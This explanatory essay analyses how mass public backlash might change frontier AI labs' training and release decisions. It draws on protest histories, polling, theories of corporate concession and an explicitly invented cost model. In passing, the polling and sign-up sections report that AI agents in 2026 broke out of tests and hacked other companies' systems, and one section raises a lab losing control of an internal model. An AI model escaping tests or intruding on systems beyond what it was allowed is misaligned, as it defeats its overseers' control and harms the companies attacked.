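# How mass public backlash could change frontier AI labs' safety and deployment decisions

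## Frontier labs, their release decisions and the public backlash

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. People have protested against these companies since 2023, at first in very small numbers. In 2026, trade unionists, environmental charities and residents of towns with planned data centres joined the protests. The possible effects of this opposition depend on which choices a lab has to make and who makes them.

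### What a lab decides, and who decides it

A lab first decides whether to start a training run, the computation, often months long, in which a model learns from data. A large run ties up tens of thousands of specialised chips, so the company commits the money before it knows what the model will be able to do. Once the model exists, the lab decides whether its own staff may use it, which is called internal deployment. This decision matters because engineers use new models to write code and run experiments, so a model can speed up work on its successor before any customer has used it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and only staff and selected partners and testers had it until its release in March 2023.

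Releasing a model involves several decisions. A lab can give access to a few chosen customers, or open the model to everyone through a website where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. It can also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as Meta did with its Llama series, but it cannot recall them once others have copied them. The lab also chooses safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous answers, and securing the model against theft. Anthropic put stricter protections around Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons capable of mass casualties. A company can slow any one of these steps without slowing the rest, so public pressure may postpone a launch by months without delaying training.

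A handful of executives make these decisions. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews test results and advises the leadership, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, chooses part of its board. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta. All four companies have published safety frameworks that specify which capabilities call for which safeguards, delays or pauses, but they can change these rules themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

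Staff and investors can constrain a lab more than its formal rules do. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Public opinion may therefore influence a lab most through the staff and investors it needs.

The law constrains frontier labs less than many outsiders assume. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A California law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a company to get permission before training a model. Campaigners have noticed that the law covers internal use poorly. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a retrospective on the group's work, records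 the group's hope of working with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, on changes that would cover internal deployment.

### The groups

PauseAI is a network of local organisations founded in 2023 by Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, says the network calls for a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. This demand concerns a lab's first decision, whether to train a model, while most public argument is about later decisions. PauseAI lobbies legislators and holds demonstrations, most of them small and outside company offices. It forbids its members from doing anything illegal.

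Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter split from PauseAI to found Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its leaders would not let them carry out illegal direct action. Stop AI wants companies never to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025, and police arrested three of them. Reichstadter was one of three people who went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices that September.

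ControlAI, set up in 2023 as an offshoot of the start-up Conjecture, buys advertising and lobbies legislators but does not organise demonstrations. Its most notable achievement, according to Transformer, is a statement on extinction risk signed by British MPs and peers.

Pull the Plug, a newer British group, starts from harms that people already feel. In *About Us*, its founders describe the movement as non-violent and say it is neither "against tech" nor "anti-AI". They ask the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions would be binding, but leave open what the assemblies would choose. In August 2026, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions in the United States launched Irreplaceable, a comparable body that seeks federal legislation.

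### How many people have marched

PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants. One of them, Joseph Miller, now directs the group and described the protest in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others brought more than 300 people to a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. The marchers wanted the companies' chief executives to publicly support a pause.

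On 11 July, hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the local news site Mission Local reported in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026). For the "Freeze AI Now" walkout on 20 October, Irreplaceable arranged rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, but the one at OpenAI's office drew about two dozen people, according to *Freeze AI Now* (2026) by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED.

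The largest protest, in November, was mainly against data centres rather than AI companies. On the 14th, an estimated 6,000 people marched through Edinburgh to the Scottish Parliament to oppose plans for very large data centres, Piper (2026) reported for the broadcaster STV in *Thousands march in Edinburgh against AI data centres*. Friends of the Earth Scotland, which campaigns against the projects, put the figure at over 6,000 in *Thousands march to stop AI data centres* (Stanners, 2026).

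A week later PauseAI marched in London from the BBC to Downing Street, but reports of the turnout differ widely. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, reports hundreds of marchers. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, reports about a thousand. *Marching Against AI Data Centres* (Allan, 2026), on a left-wing British site, reports three hundred. These sources support only a rough estimate of several hundred, possibly a thousand. On 5 December Pull the Plug and the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion took the same route with hundreds more, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

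Edinburgh drew about six times as many marchers as London, even on the highest London figure. Allan attributes the gap to geography. Most of the Edinburgh marchers belonged to local groups fighting a proposal near their homes, while London has had data centres for years and faces no wave of new applications. Allan adds that the call to halt progress towards AGI was "muted at best" in Edinburgh, and that general anxiety about AI cannot yet draw a large crowd by itself. This explanation is plausible, but Piper points out that Scottish climate campaigners march on that date every year and gave the main march over to data centres in 2026. Some of the 6,000 would probably have turned out anyway.

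The routes also changed over the year. In February and July the marchers went to the labs. In October protesters rallied outside OpenAI but addressed their demands to Congress, and in November and December marchers in London went to Downing Street. Much of the movement seems to have concluded that the companies will not stop unless somebody makes them.

### What the polls measure

Far more people dislike AI than protest against it. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025 found that half were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey of just over 3,000 adults that spring, about 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters around the start of March 2026 found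 that 46% viewed AI negatively and 26% positively, and that 57% thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

British opinion on regulation is similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found that 72% of the public would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% in 2023, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (November 2025). All four surveys predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of tests and into other companies' systems, so they may understate current public concern.

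None of these questions measures how much people care. A voter can tell a pollster that AI worries them and then vote on rent, taxes or immigration. Political scientists call the weight an issue carries in people's choices its salience. The standard measure is Gallup's open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents get no list of answers, so they have to think of AI unprompted. Through 2025 the answers clustered on government, the economy and immigration, while technology of every kind accounted for a low single-digit percentage at most. A company or politician can usually wait out widespread disapproval that decides few votes.

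Far more people have signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign than have marched with it. Foot reported that tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Two months later, its march drew a thousand people at most. Well before this, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, had explained small turnouts in a remark quoted by Transformer, saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The September sign-ups also suggest that an incident can raise the salience of AI risk faster than years of campaigning. A forecast of how labs would behave under mass backlash is therefore about a situation that has not yet happened, though several of its elements are already present.

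### Several grievances, not one

Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* opens with a speech by Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, who told marchers in London in February, "We do not agree on everything." Fournes saw this as a strength because people with different worries were all making the same request, to slow down. The range of worries also gives labs an opening, because different worries call for different remedies.

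Kim Pratt of Friends of the Earth Scotland told Piper that the proposed data centres would double the country's electricity demand and make energy more expensive. A company can address much of that by paying for its own generation and grid connections, and still train the models it had planned. It can address harm to children by changing the product. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. Military use is largely a matter of contracts, which a lab can refuse or accept with conditions while selling the same model to everyone else.

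Concerns about jobs are harder for labs to address. In *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, Royle (2026) reported for the newspaper Socialist Worker that a student at the December march spoke of graduating into a stagnant economy with widespread unemployment. A lab can fund retraining, but no filter or age check changes the fact that a large part of what it sells to businesses and investors is the prospect of doing paid work more cheaply.

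Backlash driven by fear of extinction concerns the decisions a lab is least willing to give up. In Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a 33-year-old marcher named Chris called for an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems and distinguished this from worries about cybersecurity. If the model itself is dangerous, keeping it off the market does not answer the objection, because a lab could lose control of a system that only its own engineers use.

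All of these share a complaint about consent. Protesters outside OpenAI in October carried signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", and Edinburgh marchers told STV that they wanted to take part when officials write the guidance on data centres. Pull the Plug's citizens' assemblies reflect the same complaint. Even if a lab consults people, it cannot by itself give them a binding say over a whole industry.

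Campaigners know that this leaves them open to division. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement holds together because its factions share the goal of slowing and reversing warming, and wondered whether AI's critics could ever agree on an equivalent. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who went into AI safety, feared that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would drown out the safety case, and cited data centres' water use as an example of the two sides disagreeing about facts. A lab facing such a coalition could settle with the residents and parents, while the people who fear extinction would still be holding small protests outside company offices, much as they were in 2025.

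### Five predictions

People who expect backlash to matter disagree about what it would do, and most of their forecasts come down to five.

The hopeful prediction is caution, in which labs train more slowly, test for longer and add safeguards because each further mistake would harm them more. The opposing prediction is secrecy, in which a lab keeps its strongest models for internal deployment and publishes less about them so that critics have less to attack. The third is relocation, in which companies move their data centres, and perhaps their research, to places that want them or cannot easily refuse. The fourth is government alignment, in which a lab makes itself so useful to the state, especially its armed forces and intelligence agencies, that officials shield it from the public. The last is symbolic response, in which a lab answers the criticism with a pledge, fund or advisory council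 but does not change the conduct being criticised.

A single act can fit more than one of these. Suppose a lab announces that it will hold back a powerful model for six months. The lab is being cautious if it also stops using the model internally and spends the time on tests. If its engineers instead use the model to build the next one, the delay makes the lab more secretive without slowing it down. The two cases would look much the same to outsiders.

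## How a company weighs protest against the cost of giving in

A lab choosing between caution, secrecy, relocation, government alignment and a symbolic response would want to know what it could lose with each. In a 2006 article and a 2010 book, the political scientist Joseph Luders used the American civil rights movement to develop a theory of such choices. Luders wanted to explain why some businesses in the segregated South gave in to protesters within months while others held out for years. He focused on what the businesses stood to lose, whereas earlier scholars had mostly studied the protesters' numbers and tactics.

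### Two costs

The disruption cost is what a company loses if the protest goes on. In February 1960, black students began sitting at the whites-only lunch counter of the Woolworth's store in Greensboro, North Carolina, and regular customers stayed away. A manager put the damage at about $200,000 and said profits for the year had halved. The concession cost is what the company loses by doing what the protesters ask. For Woolworth's, it was the business of white customers who might refuse to eat at a desegregated counter. The store gave in that July.

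Either cost can be high or low. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, summarise the behaviour that Luders predicts for each combination:

| | Giving in costs little | Giving in costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Protest costs little** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out |
| **Protest costs a lot** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

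The labs of 2026 look like resisters when the demand is to pause training, because protests of a few hundred people cost them little and a pause could lose them their place in the market. Mass backlash would raise the disruption cost but leave the concession cost unchanged, so the theory predicts that a lab would waver rather than pause training. Luders also counts the costs separately for each demand, so the same lab could accommodate a data centre's neighbours while resisting the campaign for a pause.

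Turner and De Fazio's own case, the government of Northern Ireland in 1968, illustrates wavering. Under pressure from civil rights marches and from London, the prime minister, Terence O'Neill, offered fairer allocation of housing and an ombudsman to hear complaints, but he did not offer every adult a vote in local elections, one of the movement's main demands. This partial concession divided the movement. Moderate groups called a truce, while the more radical People's Democracy planned another march.

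The best statistical evidence on the sit-ins supports much of Luders's account. Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, compared 334 Southern cities, controlling for local conditions that might have caused both protest and desegregation. They found that a sit-in greatly increased a city's chance of desegregating its lunch counters, and that protest in nearby cities also helped. Counters were more likely to desegregate where opposition was weak and black residents had economic leverage.

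Their history of the negotiations also shows that how much a company risks by conceding depends on what its competitors do. In Austin, the managers of two national chains, Woolworth's and Kress, refused to desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them, because they feared standing out as "Yankee Merchants". Six Nashville stores solved this problem by opening their counters to everyone at the same time, on a trial basis and without advance publicity. A government can also prevent concessions, as the city commission in Albany, Georgia, did when it blocked businesses that were ready to concede. A lab's executives would face the Austin managers' problem if they slowed down alone, because customers could move to a competitor that hadn't slowed down.

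### Pressure without a law

The economist David Baron coined the term "private politics" for attempts to change a company's conduct by direct pressure rather than through legislation or the courts. In Baron's theory, campaigners look for a company that they can harm at reasonable cost and that can grant what they want, and they must convince it that the harm will stop if it agrees. Some companies anticipate this and change their conduct early to avoid becoming a target. *Private Politics and Public Interest* (2014) cites McDonald's, which changed its practices on animal welfare and antibiotic use partly in response to campaigns and partly in anticipation of them.

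Campaigners often press a secondary target, a company or community that the real target depends on. Few Western consumers could have named Foxconn, which assembles Apple's products in China, but they knew Apple. After press reports of illegal overtime, unsafe conditions and suicides at Foxconn's factories, Apple agreed to improve conditions there. Opponents of genetically modified food likewise pressed retailers to put pressure on seed companies. For a frontier lab, the equivalents would be its business customers, the banks and insurers behind its data centres, the cloud companies that rent it computing power, and the towns where the data centres stand. It might be easier for any of these to stop dealing with the lab than for the lab to abandon its plans.

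However, direct pressure on a company may change only its language. Hiatt and Lee (2019), in *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics*, studied American petroleum companies from 1982 to 2010, when climate activists protested against the companies and testified at congressional hearings. Testimony led companies to adopt new internal practices, while protests led them to change how they presented themselves to outsiders. Companies facing more of one kind of pressure were also less likely to respond to the other. The study covers only one industry, and activists may have been invited to testify when Congress was already close to acting, but its findings suggest that AI protesters had good reason to turn from the labs' offices towards Congress and Downing Street during 2026.

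### What protest does to a share price

A company's share price is one measure of disruption cost. Brayden King and Sarah Soule used it in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), a study of 342 protests against listed American companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. They used 239 days of earlier trading to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market. They then added up the differences between actual and expected returns from 20 days before the protest to five days after it. They started early because investors often hear of protests in advance. On average, the shares finished about 1% below the expected level.

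The true effect may be smaller. Some protests coincided with other news about the company, such as an earnings announcement or a lawsuit. When King and Soule removed those cases, 274 protests remained and the average shortfall fell from 1.03% to 0.40%. The statistical evidence for any shortfall also became much weaker.

To the researchers' surprise, neither the size of a protest, the presence of a boycott nor the number of organisations involved made a clear difference. The average protest had only about 90 participants, so the finding on size is weak evidence about crowds of many thousands. The subject of the protest mattered more. With other factors held constant, protests about labour issues were associated with returns about 4 percentage points lower, and protests about consumer issues with returns about 5.6 points lower. Each additional paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times* was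 associated with a further loss of 0.1 points. Companies that the newspaper had already covered heavily lost less, probably because investors knew their faults.

Given these results, investors in AI labs might take a protest about harm to children who use chatbots seriously, because that is a consumer issue. Fear of extinction is neither a consumer nor a labour issue in King and Soule's sense. Job losses fit their labour category only loosely, because the people at risk mostly work for the lab's customers and cannot disrupt the lab by striking. The labs are also among the companies that get the most media coverage, which should weaken the effect of any single demonstration.

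The study covers investors' first reactions in one country, and King and Soule did not measure whether the companies then changed anything. Biggs and Andrews make the same point about this line of research, which they say shows that protest can inflict costs but not whether they are large enough to win real concessions.

### When companies say yes

In *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, Eesley and Lenox (2006) examined more than 600 actions between 1971 and 2003 by secondary stakeholders, groups such as campaigners who have no contract with the company and own no part of it. An earlier theory held that such a group matters to managers who see it as powerful, legitimate and urgent. Eesley and Lenox instead judged how much a group mattered by what the company did.

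This approach suits the question about AI labs because executives can sincerely call public concern important and still do nothing about it. But campaigners tend to ask for things they think a company might grant, which makes companies look more yielding than they are. Private agreements may never enter the data, which makes companies look less yielding.

*What drives firm response to stakeholders?* (2014), a research brief from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, reports that companies have been more responsive when the group making a request has greater financial assets, when the public appears to regard the issue as legitimate, and when the group makes its request to several companies at once. The campaign for a pause roughly meets the second and third conditions, since polls show wide public support for safety rules and it makes the same demand of every lab, but it has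 little money compared with the companies it opposes. The brief gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether two favourable conditions make up for an unfavourable one.

### An illustration with invented figures

A simple calculation can show how the two costs might affect which of the five responses a company chooses. The numbers are all invented and are not estimates for any real lab.

Let D be the loss that the lab expects from public pressure if it does nothing. Each response r has a cost of its own, c_r, and removes a share of the pressure, e_r. The lab picks the response with the lowest total:

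total cost = c_r + (1 − e_r) × D

Caution removes most of the pressure, but it is expensive because it delays products. A symbolic response costs almost nothing but leaves most of the pressure in place. The table gives costs in millions of dollars, first for an expected loss of $600 million and then for one of $1,800 million.

| Response | Own cost (c) | Share of pressure removed (e) | Total if D = 600 | Total if D = 1,800 |
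|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 500 | 0.8 | 620 | 860 |
| Secrecy | 100 | 0.4 | 460 | 1,180 |
| Relocation | 300 | 0.3 | 720 | 1,560 |
| Government alignment | 150 | 0.5 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Symbolic response | 20 | 0.2 | 500 | 1,460 |

At an expected loss of 600, government alignment is the cheapest option, and secrecy costs only slightly more. At 1,800, caution is cheapest. The lab does nothing while the expected loss is below 100, makes symbolic gestures up to 400, turns to secrecy up to 500, aligns with the government up to about 1,170, and becomes cautious beyond that. Relocation is never the cheapest here, because government alignment costs less and removes more pressure. On these figures, a movement that doubled the expected loss from 300 to 600 would move the lab from symbolic gestures to government alignment without slowing training.

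If rival labs also slow down, the cautious lab loses fewer customers to them, so the cost of caution falls from 500 to 200. Its total at the original pressure of 600 is then 320, the lowest of the five, even though the campaigners have not raised the pressure. The same reasoning explains why the Nashville stores decided to act together, and it suggests that a rule binding every lab could achieve more than a much larger protest against one of them.

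Campaigners could also try to make the other responses fail, for instance by exposing secrecy or mocking empty pledges. In this example that would not be enough, because even if the four alternatives to caution removed no pressure, the lab would lose 600 by doing nothing and 620 by being cautious.

The calculation also assumes that the lab uses one response at a time, but a real lab could combine several. Suppose it combines secrecy, government alignment and a symbolic response, and each removes its usual share of the pressure left by the others. Together they cost 270 and leave 24% of the pressure. With an expected loss of 1,800, the total is 702, compared with 860 for caution alone. The cheapest combination would include caution only if the expected loss passed about 2,400. The effect of rivals slowing down is more robust. With caution at 200, the cheapest combination includes caution at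 both levels of pressure. The lab adds a symbolic response at 600, and both secrecy and a symbolic response at 1,800.

Luders's theory also leaves out leaders' convictions. Sidney Smyer, a property magnate in Birmingham, Alabama, led the city's white elite towards integration in 1963 because of a boycott and the disruption around it. ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons* quotes him as saying at the time, "I'm still a segregationist." William Craig, Northern Ireland's minister of home affairs in 1968, followed his beliefs instead. He faced high costs whether he conceded or not, so the theory predicts that he would waver, but he resisted throughout and lost his post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the theory should count emotional and ideological costs too.

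A frontier lab could have unusually strong reasons not to give in to protest. Some executives believe AI will cure diseases, or that a less careful rival will build it if they don't, and they would see a pause as a moral failure as well as a commercial one. Others think AI could kill everyone and might welcome a reason to slow down.

### Where labs are exposed and where they are shielded

Labs depend heavily on a small number of researchers and engineers, who can quickly find work elsewhere. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire. Public hostility could have a similar effect if it made a lab an embarrassing place to work. It could also backfire, because the employees most worried about the technology would tend to leave first, and the remaining staff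 would be keener to press on.

Business customers are a second weak point. A company that buys access to a model can often switch to a competitor's with modest changes to its software, so a campaign against one lab could quickly reduce that lab's sales. But most of the money would go to other labs, so customers can punish one lab more easily than they can slow the industry. Only a few labs supply the most capable models, and businesses that boycotted all of them would give up tools that their own competitors were still using.

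Labs also need land, power and usually the approval of local officials for the data centres that run their models. Residents can vote those officials out even if they never buy anything from a lab. A few hundred determined people may therefore have more influence when they oppose a local data centre than when they protest outside a headquarters in San Francisco.

Labs' sources of money have protected them against this. Private investors in OpenAI and Anthropic accepted years of losses in the hope of very large profits, and Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising. Ordinary disruption is also small compared with the sums involved. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, and the $600 million in the example above would be about 1.4% of that. A lab with such losses can survive a bad quarter of sales but would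 not last long without investors' money.

Government customers also help protect a lab from public backlash. An army or intelligence agency that relies on a lab's models is unlikely to join a boycott and has its own reasons to help the lab get electricity and building permits. It can also make demands in return, which gives the lab another party to satisfy.

### What a stock-market listing changes

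Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and briefly reached $114.99. They closed at $97.17, up 17% on the offer price on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, described the company as among the most valuable on any exchange.

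Anthropic's stock market listing gives its critics a public measure of the harm they do to the company. A listed lab learns what investors think of it every trading day, instead of having to wait until it next raises money. If King and Soule's averages applied to a company worth $1.3 trillion, a protest would reduce its value by about $5 billion to $13 billion. Shareholders would bear that loss, and the company's cash would not be reduced. The loss would also be very hard to distinguish from other movements in the share price, which fell by about 13% between the opening and the close on the first day of trading.

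Investors may react even less. A protest lowers a share price mainly by giving investors new information, and Anthropic had already warned them in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted by Tangermann). People who bought shares after reading this are unlikely to sell because protesters repeat it. They would be more likely to sell after an incident that damaged sales or brought in regulators.

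A stock market listing also lets many more critics use lawsuits and shareholder votes to put pressure on a lab. Eesley, Decelles and Lenox (2021), in *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom*, found that religious groups and activist investors prefer these methods, while traditional activist groups rely on protests and boycotts. Protests and boycotts were associated with media attention, and lawsuits and shareholder votes with investors' perceptions of risk. Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the shares on offer for ordinary investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, so some of the lab's critics could own part of it. They could not easily take control, because the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust still chooses some of the directors.

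Securities law makes two of the five responses riskier. A listed company must disclose important risks and report its results regularly, and shareholders can sue if its statements mislead them. A safety pledge that the company does not intend to keep could become evidence in such a lawsuit, and the company would find it harder to avoid mentioning an internal model that had caused serious trouble.

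But a listing raises the cost of caution too. If Anthropic announced a six-month delay, its shares could fall the same morning, which would hurt both employees paid partly in stock and small investors who had just bought in. In Luders's terms, the costs of protest and of giving in both rise, and a company facing both tends to waver. With the $81.3 billion, Anthropic can wait for the pressure to pass, or afford a pause if its leaders want one. OpenAI has delayed its own listing, so it does not yet face daily pressure from a public share price. Shareholders who disliked a pause at Anthropic could sell and buy Alphabet's shares within minutes, so a listed lab has even more reason to want its rivals bound by the same rule.

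## The view that backlash makes labs more cautious

With the invented figures above, caution was the cheapest response only when public pressure was very costly. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that pressure on AI companies could become that costly within twenty years. He expects many people to start seeing AI as evil, much as they see chemical weapons or human cloning, and thinks this stigma could slow the industry more than regulation would.

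### How stigma would reach a training run

In Miller's account, the stigma comes from harms that people already understand. Lawyers, accountants and programmers who lost their jobs to AI would have the education and free time to organise. Sexual uses of AI would offend both religious conservatives and feminists, and criminals or terrorists would eventually use AI to kill people. The companies could disown each case, but the public would notice that AI was involved in all of them.

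Stigma would then deprive a lab of staff, money and services. AI researchers are used to admiration, and many would leave if their friends and families were ashamed of the work. The lab might then have too few people for a large training run, or might have to promise stricter safeguards to keep those who remained. Investors who avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too, leaving less money for chips. A parent company such as Alphabet might sell or close its lab to protect its other businesses. Cloud companies, banks and law firms could refuse to work with the lab for fear of sharing its reputation. Laws against training would also be easier to pass and enforce, because neighbours and colleagues would report people who broke them.

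Miller's argument has the advantage that the public needn't understand safety frameworks or win a vote in Congress. But it requires a very broad and intense moral reaction, and there is little sign of one among the investors who bought Anthropic's shares. Attitudes also differ between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 80% of Chinese respondents said that products using AI excited them, compared with 34% of Americans. If only Americans and Europeans came to despise AI research, much of the talent and money could move to other countries.

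### Permission, promises and friction

Others who worry about AI safety expect public hostility to work in three less dramatic ways. First, it could encourage people who already have influence to use it. In the early 1900s, American journalists attacked industrial monopolies partly because readers wanted such stories, and their reporting made it easier for Theodore Roosevelt to act against the companies. Similarly, a lab engineer who thinks a model is unsafe risks less personally by objecting or going to the press if the public is likely to be sympathetic. The objection could change an internal safety group's advice about a release.

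Public hostility also leads companies to make promises. Some are insincere, but employees, investors and regulators can still hold the company to them. For example, a manager who wanted to skip a test would have to explain to colleagues why the lab was breaking its published safety framework.

The remaining mechanism is legal and political friction. Even a failed bill gives a lab's lawyers a reason to recommend more testing before a launch, because the next bill might pass, or an ambitious state attorney general might make an example of the next lab to cause an accident. Voters are usually better at stopping things than at starting them, which favours people who want AI to slow down. But this mechanism depends on politicians believing that the issue will affect votes, and few voters have named AI as the country's most important problem.

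PauseAI's case for protest depends mostly on governments. Its organisers argue that no company can stop while its rivals continue, so they want an international treaty that binds every company. Protests are meant to show politicians that voters care, and an executive who publicly supported a pause would make it easier for politicians to act. If this worked, executives would have to satisfy a regulator before beginning a large training run.

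### Police and facial recognition

In June 2020 a sudden mass movement led IBM, Amazon and Microsoft to limit sales of facial recognition software. Civil liberties groups had warned for years that the software was less accurate for people of colour and could lead to wrongful arrests. George Floyd, a black man, died on 25 May after a Minneapolis police officer knelt on his neck, and protests spread across the United States. All three companies had limited sales within three weeks of his death.

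IBM acted first. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition service for a year. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until there was a federal law, according to Reuters' *Microsoft bans face-recognition sales to police as Big Tech take a stand* (2020).

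IBM's promise was the broadest and has held up worst. The company removed Krishna's letter from its website in early 2022, according to TechSpot. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract to build a system for the British Home Office that matches faces and other biometric data. Liberty Investigates revealed the deal in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The contract runs until June 2028, according to the Home Office's notice, *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023). The system serves police investigations as well as passports and immigration. Critics cited in Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* said that searching for one face among many broke the 2020 commitment. IBM denied this, and the words "general purpose" in its promise left it room to build a system for a single customer.

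Amazon extended its one-year suspension of police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition service, "until further notice" in May 2021, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The suspension was still in the service terms of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in May 2026, with an exception for finding missing people. It covers only "police departments" that compare faces in criminal investigations. Other clauses set conditions for law enforcement agencies that use the service, including that a trained person must exercise judgement before any action that could affect someone's civil liberties. In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Computer Weekly reported, though Amazon denied that it had relaxed its policy. A former employee, Charles Forrest, has accused the company of selling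 the service to British law enforcement. Amazon says it kept its word, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

Microsoft has kept its restrictions and added to them. In July 2025, five years after the protests, it still prohibited American police departments from using its face recognition service. It also began to require all customers to apply for access to the service and say how they would use it. In 2024 it barred police anywhere in the world from using its Azure OpenAI service to identify people in real time through body-worn or dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update.

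Two of the three companies kept their main restriction for at least five years, long after the protests ended. This probably cost them little, because most police departments bought from lesser-known firms, as the journalist Joseph Pisani noted in 2021. For the same reason, the restrictions changed policing less than they changed the three companies. In Luders's terms, the companies faced a high disruption cost and a low concession cost, and they conceded as his theory predicts.

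The protests also came at the end of a long campaign. Amazon's shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition on 27 May, two days after Floyd's death. Isedua Oribhabor of the digital rights group Access Now, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, attributed Amazon's decision to "years of pressure" from civil society groups and investors. The companies already knew what critics wanted them to stop selling when the protests began. Sudden public anger at AI labs would probably achieve most where campaigners had prepared an equally specific request.

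### Cage-free eggs

Campaigns against battery cages show how pressure can work without mass protest. From about 2015, animal welfare groups asked restaurant chains, hotels and supermarkets to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a fixed date, and threatened to embarrass the companies that refused. After McDonald's agreed in September 2015, hundreds of others followed. Each pledge made the next one easier, because a company no longer had to fear being the only one with higher costs.

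Campaigners have since won more than 2,000 such pledges worldwide. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of the campaign groups, reported that companies had fulfilled 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2023. McDonald's met its US pledge about two years early. But the 89% figure gives a small hotel group the same weight as a national supermarket chain, and some of the largest buyers have fallen short. Kroger, an American supermarket chain, replaced its goal of 100% cage-free eggs by 2025 with one of about 70% by 2030. The share of American hens kept cage-free rose from roughly a tenth in 2016 to about 40% in 2024, partly because of laws in California and other states.

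These campaigns are good evidence that companies can keep promises they made under pressure. The promises had deadlines, outsiders could check them, and keeping them raised the price of an egg slightly. A lab could make similar promises about its products, such as independent testing before every release. A promise not to train a more capable model would be much more expensive to keep and harder for outsiders to check.

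### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In 2025 some Microsoft employees campaigned against the company's work for the Israeli military during the war in Gaza. In May Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the military had used the company's technology to harm people. On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and noted that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use.

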